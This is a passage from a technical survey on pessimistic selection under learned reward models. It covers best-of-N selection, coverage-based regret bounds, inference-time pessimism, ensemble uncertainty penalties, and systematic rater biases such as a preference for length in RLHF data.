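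Adding a seventh policy, an imitation of the recorded behaviour, reduced the regret of pessimistic selection from 0.181 to 0.036 with the same data and fitted model. In five new environments, regret fell from 0.261 to 0.040. But the recorded behaviour favoured good actions in all these tasks. When the researchers swapped the rewards of the two actions, adding the imitation policy increased regret in four of the five environments, and the average rose from 0.137 to 0.269. The penalties used here were heuristic and the task violated the method's assumptions, so the results do not contradict the proofs for valid bounds.

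Valid lower bounds can produce the same effect on a smaller scale, because a new option with little uncertainty can displace a better one whose lower bound is loose. Suppose the three-arm example gains an arm E, known to be worth exactly 0.15. LCB switches to E from A, whose lower bound is 0.10, even though A's average is 0.20 and, with a flat prior, A has a 69% probability of being better than E.

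Scoring each candidate separately also ignores errors that they share. In an example from Sayah Varg and colleagues, one policy is worth 2 + u and another is worth u, where u could be anything from −10 to 10. Each value is uncertain by ±10, but the first policy is always better by 2. Only the uncertainty in their difference matters for choosing between them, and here it is zero.

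## Pessimism about learned reward models, 2023 to 2026

In the hospital examples, the reward was a recorded outcome such as survival. Developers of language models often have no such measure of whether an answer is good, so they learn one from human judgements. Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The developers then fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r, by making the recorded choices as likely as possible under the formula

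P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

In the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scored option is preferred. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change this probability, so comparisons can only determine differences between scores.

Developers can train the language model to write answers with high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They can also leave the model unchanged, have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Both are offline problems, because the comparisons are fixed while the optimized answers move away from those the raters saw. The simplest analysis treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. No backup then spreads errors, so any failure comes from errors in the scores.

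### One lucky comparison

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the greedy choice can fail no matter how many comparisons there are. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In their example, the two features that matter have weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
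|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 with answer 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with answer 1, one with answer 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | One with answer 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | None |

Answer 2 wins its single comparison with answer 3 about 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted model gives the first feature a positive weight, because no other comparison provides information about that feature. With many comparisons, the greedy choice is then usually answer 1, which has a regret of 1, so expected regret stays near 0.27 as n grows.

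The pessimistic version scores each policy by its lowest value over a confidence region for the weights. Only one comparison is used to estimate the first feature's weight, while the other n − 1 are used to estimate the second's, so with 1,000 comparisons the penalty on answer 2 is about 32 times the penalty on answer 4. The rule avoids answers 1 and 2, and its regret falls at least as fast as 1/√n. It can choose answer 4 even though no rater saw it, because comparisons of answers 1 and 2 reveal the value of its only feature.

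Selection and poor coverage both contribute to the greedy rule's failure. The rule selects a lucky result, and the luck never averages out because the data always contain just one comparison of that kind.

Comparisons give information only about differences in reward between answers, and the penalty has to reflect this too. If two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first feature, so a penalty computed separately for each answer could be arbitrarily large. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the features of a reference answer, which cancels the uncertainty shared by all the answers.

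Neural networks do not provide such a confidence region directly. Instead, developers commonly penalize the trained model for moving away from the original one. Zhu and colleagues offer their theorem as a rationale for this penalty, which is proximal in Buckman and colleagues' terms.

### What happens as N grows

*Best-of-N* selection draws N answers from a base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising N strengthens the selection, while coverage depends on how often the base model gives good answers. Researchers can therefore study selection bias and distribution shift partly separately.

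Suppose, as in the earlier example of ten options, that true quality and scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the amount by which the winner's score then overstates its quality:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) σκ + c

Here h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. The first term is the optimizer's curse. The second term, c, is the average error common to all candidates and does not affect their ranking.

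In this case h² is ½ and c is 0, so with ten answers the figures are the same as before, an average winning score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09. With 1,000 answers, they rise to 4.58 and 2.29. Quality and disappointment (the score minus the quality) both roughly double. When all the scores are equally noisy, selection makes the winning score overstate quality, but it doesn't make a larger N harmful.

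The result is different if the largest errors occur on rare answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but scores slightly higher than any good answer, while all other bad answers score much lower. Best-of-N succeeds if the N samples include a good answer and none of these misleading ones.

| N | Success if 10% of answers are good | Success if 1% are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 9% |
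| 50 | 95% | 38% |
| 250 | 78% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |

Better coverage raises the peak and moves it to a smaller N, but it does not prevent the fall. Experiments show the same rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used best-of-N with a small language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. Scores that were equally noisy for every answer cannot explain that fall, so the errors must have been worse among the highest-scoring answers.

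The separation is imperfect because raising N also allows more distribution shift. Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as under the base model.

### A coverage condition and a pessimistic alternative

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express this trade-off as a bound on regret. They measure coverage by

C = average of π\*(y)/π₀(y), over answers y drawn from π\*

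where π₀ is the base model and π\* is a good policy to compete with. If π\* picks only good answers, in the same proportions as the base model, C is 1 divided by the share of good answers. It is 10 and 100 in the two columns of the table. This is an average ratio, which can be much smaller than the largest ratio used in many earlier proofs of single-policy coverage.

Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's answers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of best-of-N is at most

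C/N + √(Nε²)

once N is large enough relative to C. The first term falls as good answers become more likely to appear in the draw. The second rises as selection reaches answers with larger errors. With the best N, the bound is (Cε²)^(1/3). No method can guarantee better than a constant times √(Cε²), which is smaller. If Cε² is 0.001, for example, these expressions are 0.1 and about 0.03. Best-of-N reaches the better rate if the largest ratio is bounded too, with that ratio in place of C.

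The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, chooses answers with probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × max{ [r(y) − λ]/β, 0 }

The algorithm estimates λ from the sampled answers so that the probabilities add up to 1, then draws an answer by rejection sampling. These probabilities maximize the average score minus β times a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is half the sum of squares that appeared in conservative Q-learning, with the base model in place of the behaviour policy.

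In the table's example, let the good and misleading answers score about 1 and the rest 0. With β = 0.01, the pessimistic rule succeeds about 99% of the time if 10% of answers are good and 91% of the time if 1% are. These rates stay the same as N grows, because a slightly higher score gives an answer only slightly more weight. With β = 0.05, the success rate when 1% of answers are good falls to 21%, because the penalty makes the rule keep choosing ordinary bad answers. The right β therefore depends on coverage. In theory it is √(ε²/C), which gives regret on the order of √(Cε²).

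Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 8,192 draws per question. For the base model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, best-of-N with the smallest reward model reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because it uses the best β but keeps N fixed. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gaps were small because answers were either right or wrong. The average and largest ratios are then the same for the best policy, so a tuned best-of-N should be close to optimal.

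### Other standards and other penalties

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, questioned the measure of success and instead judged a method by its win rate, the probability that its answer beats one from the base model. They measured the reward model's error by how often it misorders two typical answers. Under these measures, best-of-N with a tuned N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues' examples of its suboptimality involve rare answers with very high rewards, which hardly affect the win rate. Whether pessimism has an advantage therefore depends on the measure of success, as it does in Xiao and colleagues' work on bandits.

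Too large an N is still harmful under the win rate, so Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from the top 1/M of the sampled answers. In the table's example, with many draws and 10% good answers, picking from the top tenth succeeds 99% of the time. If only 1% are good, picking from the top tenth succeeds 10% of the time, and picking from the top hundredth succeeds 90% of the time. The top thousandth contains only misleading answers. M no longer has to change with N, but someone still has to choose it.

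*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the degree of pessimism for each prompt. Its analysis favours optimism when high scores are rare and pessimism when many answers score near the maximum. The method uses the scores to estimate which case applies, and it did better than fixed strategies in the paper's tests. But a cluster of high scores can come from good answers or from a shared mistake, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

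Yu and colleagues penalize individual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the base model, and use the network's prediction error as the penalty. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

| Task | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
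| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On the two harder tasks, selecting answers by the penalty alone, without the reward model, worked best. This rule picks the most familiar-looking answer, so its success there does not come from correcting inflated scores. It resembles the offline agents that learned good behaviour from wrong rewards because staying close to the data was enough. Networks that predicted the features more accurately also tended to give worse selections, which suggests that the penalty measures unfamiliarity rather than the likely error in the score.

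A more common approach is to train several reward models and penalize disagreement between them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several such penalties from one worst-case formula. If an answer's possible rewards have a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula replaces its score with

μ − σ²/(2β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the original model. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation that treats exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal, and this produces μ + σ²/(2β), a bonus for uncertainty. Maximizing the ordinary expected reward under the same penalty would use μ. The same uncertainty can therefore justify a penalty, a bonus or neither, depending on the objective. All three give the same score when σ is zero, and the estimated σ is zero if every reward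 model makes the same mistake.

### Errors that more comparisons do not remove

Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters share a slight preference for long answers and choose the longer one 53% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so a pessimistic estimate that subtracts a penalty of two standard errors is 52%, still above the correct 50%. With a million comparisons, the pessimistic estimate is 52.9%. More data shrinks the penalty toward zero but leaves the 3-point bias unchanged, so the reward model becomes more confident in a wrong estimate.

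*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same shift, from 50% to 53%, to illustrate how a reward model learns biases that raters share. The shift makes the fitted score of the longer answer 0.12 too high. Even with an error this small, best-of-N will always pick the longest of 100 equally good answers if they differ only in length and longer ones always score higher.

Such biases are common in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that human preferences are confounded with length and that training on them greatly amplifies a slight skew in the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested several superficial features and found that trained models' preferences conflicted with those of most people in 39.4% of evaluations. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with human ones. Some of the error therefore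 arises in training, even where people do not share the preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that length bias persists in reward models, testing for it by checking whether wordiness makes a model choose the wrong answer to a mathematics question.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, provide a formal analysis. They begin with a standard model of ratings:

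rating = true reward + bias + random noise

Both the reward and the bias depend on the state and action, so if the bias reverses the order of the two best actions, no amount of data can identify the better one. For example, suppose a short answer is worth 0.8 and a long one 0.7, and raters add 0.2 for length. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and each answer has ten ratings, the short answer has the higher average 41% of the time. With 10,000 ratings each, it almost never does, so expected regret rises from 0.06 to 0.1. LCB makes the same choice as the greedy rule because both answers have the same number of ratings.

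Ji and colleagues then study a milder bias that distorts the size of rewards but preserves their order on average. For example, a rater's average rating might be the square of the true reward. LCB's regret may then not shrink with more data, even when the data cover the best action well, because a penalty based only on the variance underestimates how often extreme ratings occur. A larger penalty, based on the full noise distribution, fixes this. But the distortion also slows learning when the data cover every action equally, whatever the penalty. With squared rewards, regret can fall as slowly as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of the usual four.

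Ji and colleagues show that learning from comparisons can require more data than learning from ratings if the same bias affects both. The advantage of comparisons in their theory comes from assuming that people are less biased when comparing than when rating.

Data splitting does not help with systematic error either, because both halves contain it. Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which past treatments were assigned at random and the fitted model is accurate, stable and calibrated on the historical data. But the model's functional form is wrong, and optimization selects the treatment for which that error matters most. The predicted gain can be arbitrarily large while the true gain is zero, even with data splitting.

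Developers can try to correct a known bias directly, but *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that reducing one bias can redirect optimization to another, and that suppressing length can remove useful content. A penalty for departing from the base model can be applied without identifying the bias. This penalty does not shrink with more data, which is a drawback when the error comes from sampling but useful here, because systematic error does not shrink either. Huang and colleagues' guarantee covers systematic error, because ε² includes every difference between the fitted and true rewards, whatever its cause. But choosing β requires an estimate of ε, and testing the reward model on new comparisons from the same raters would miss the bias they share.
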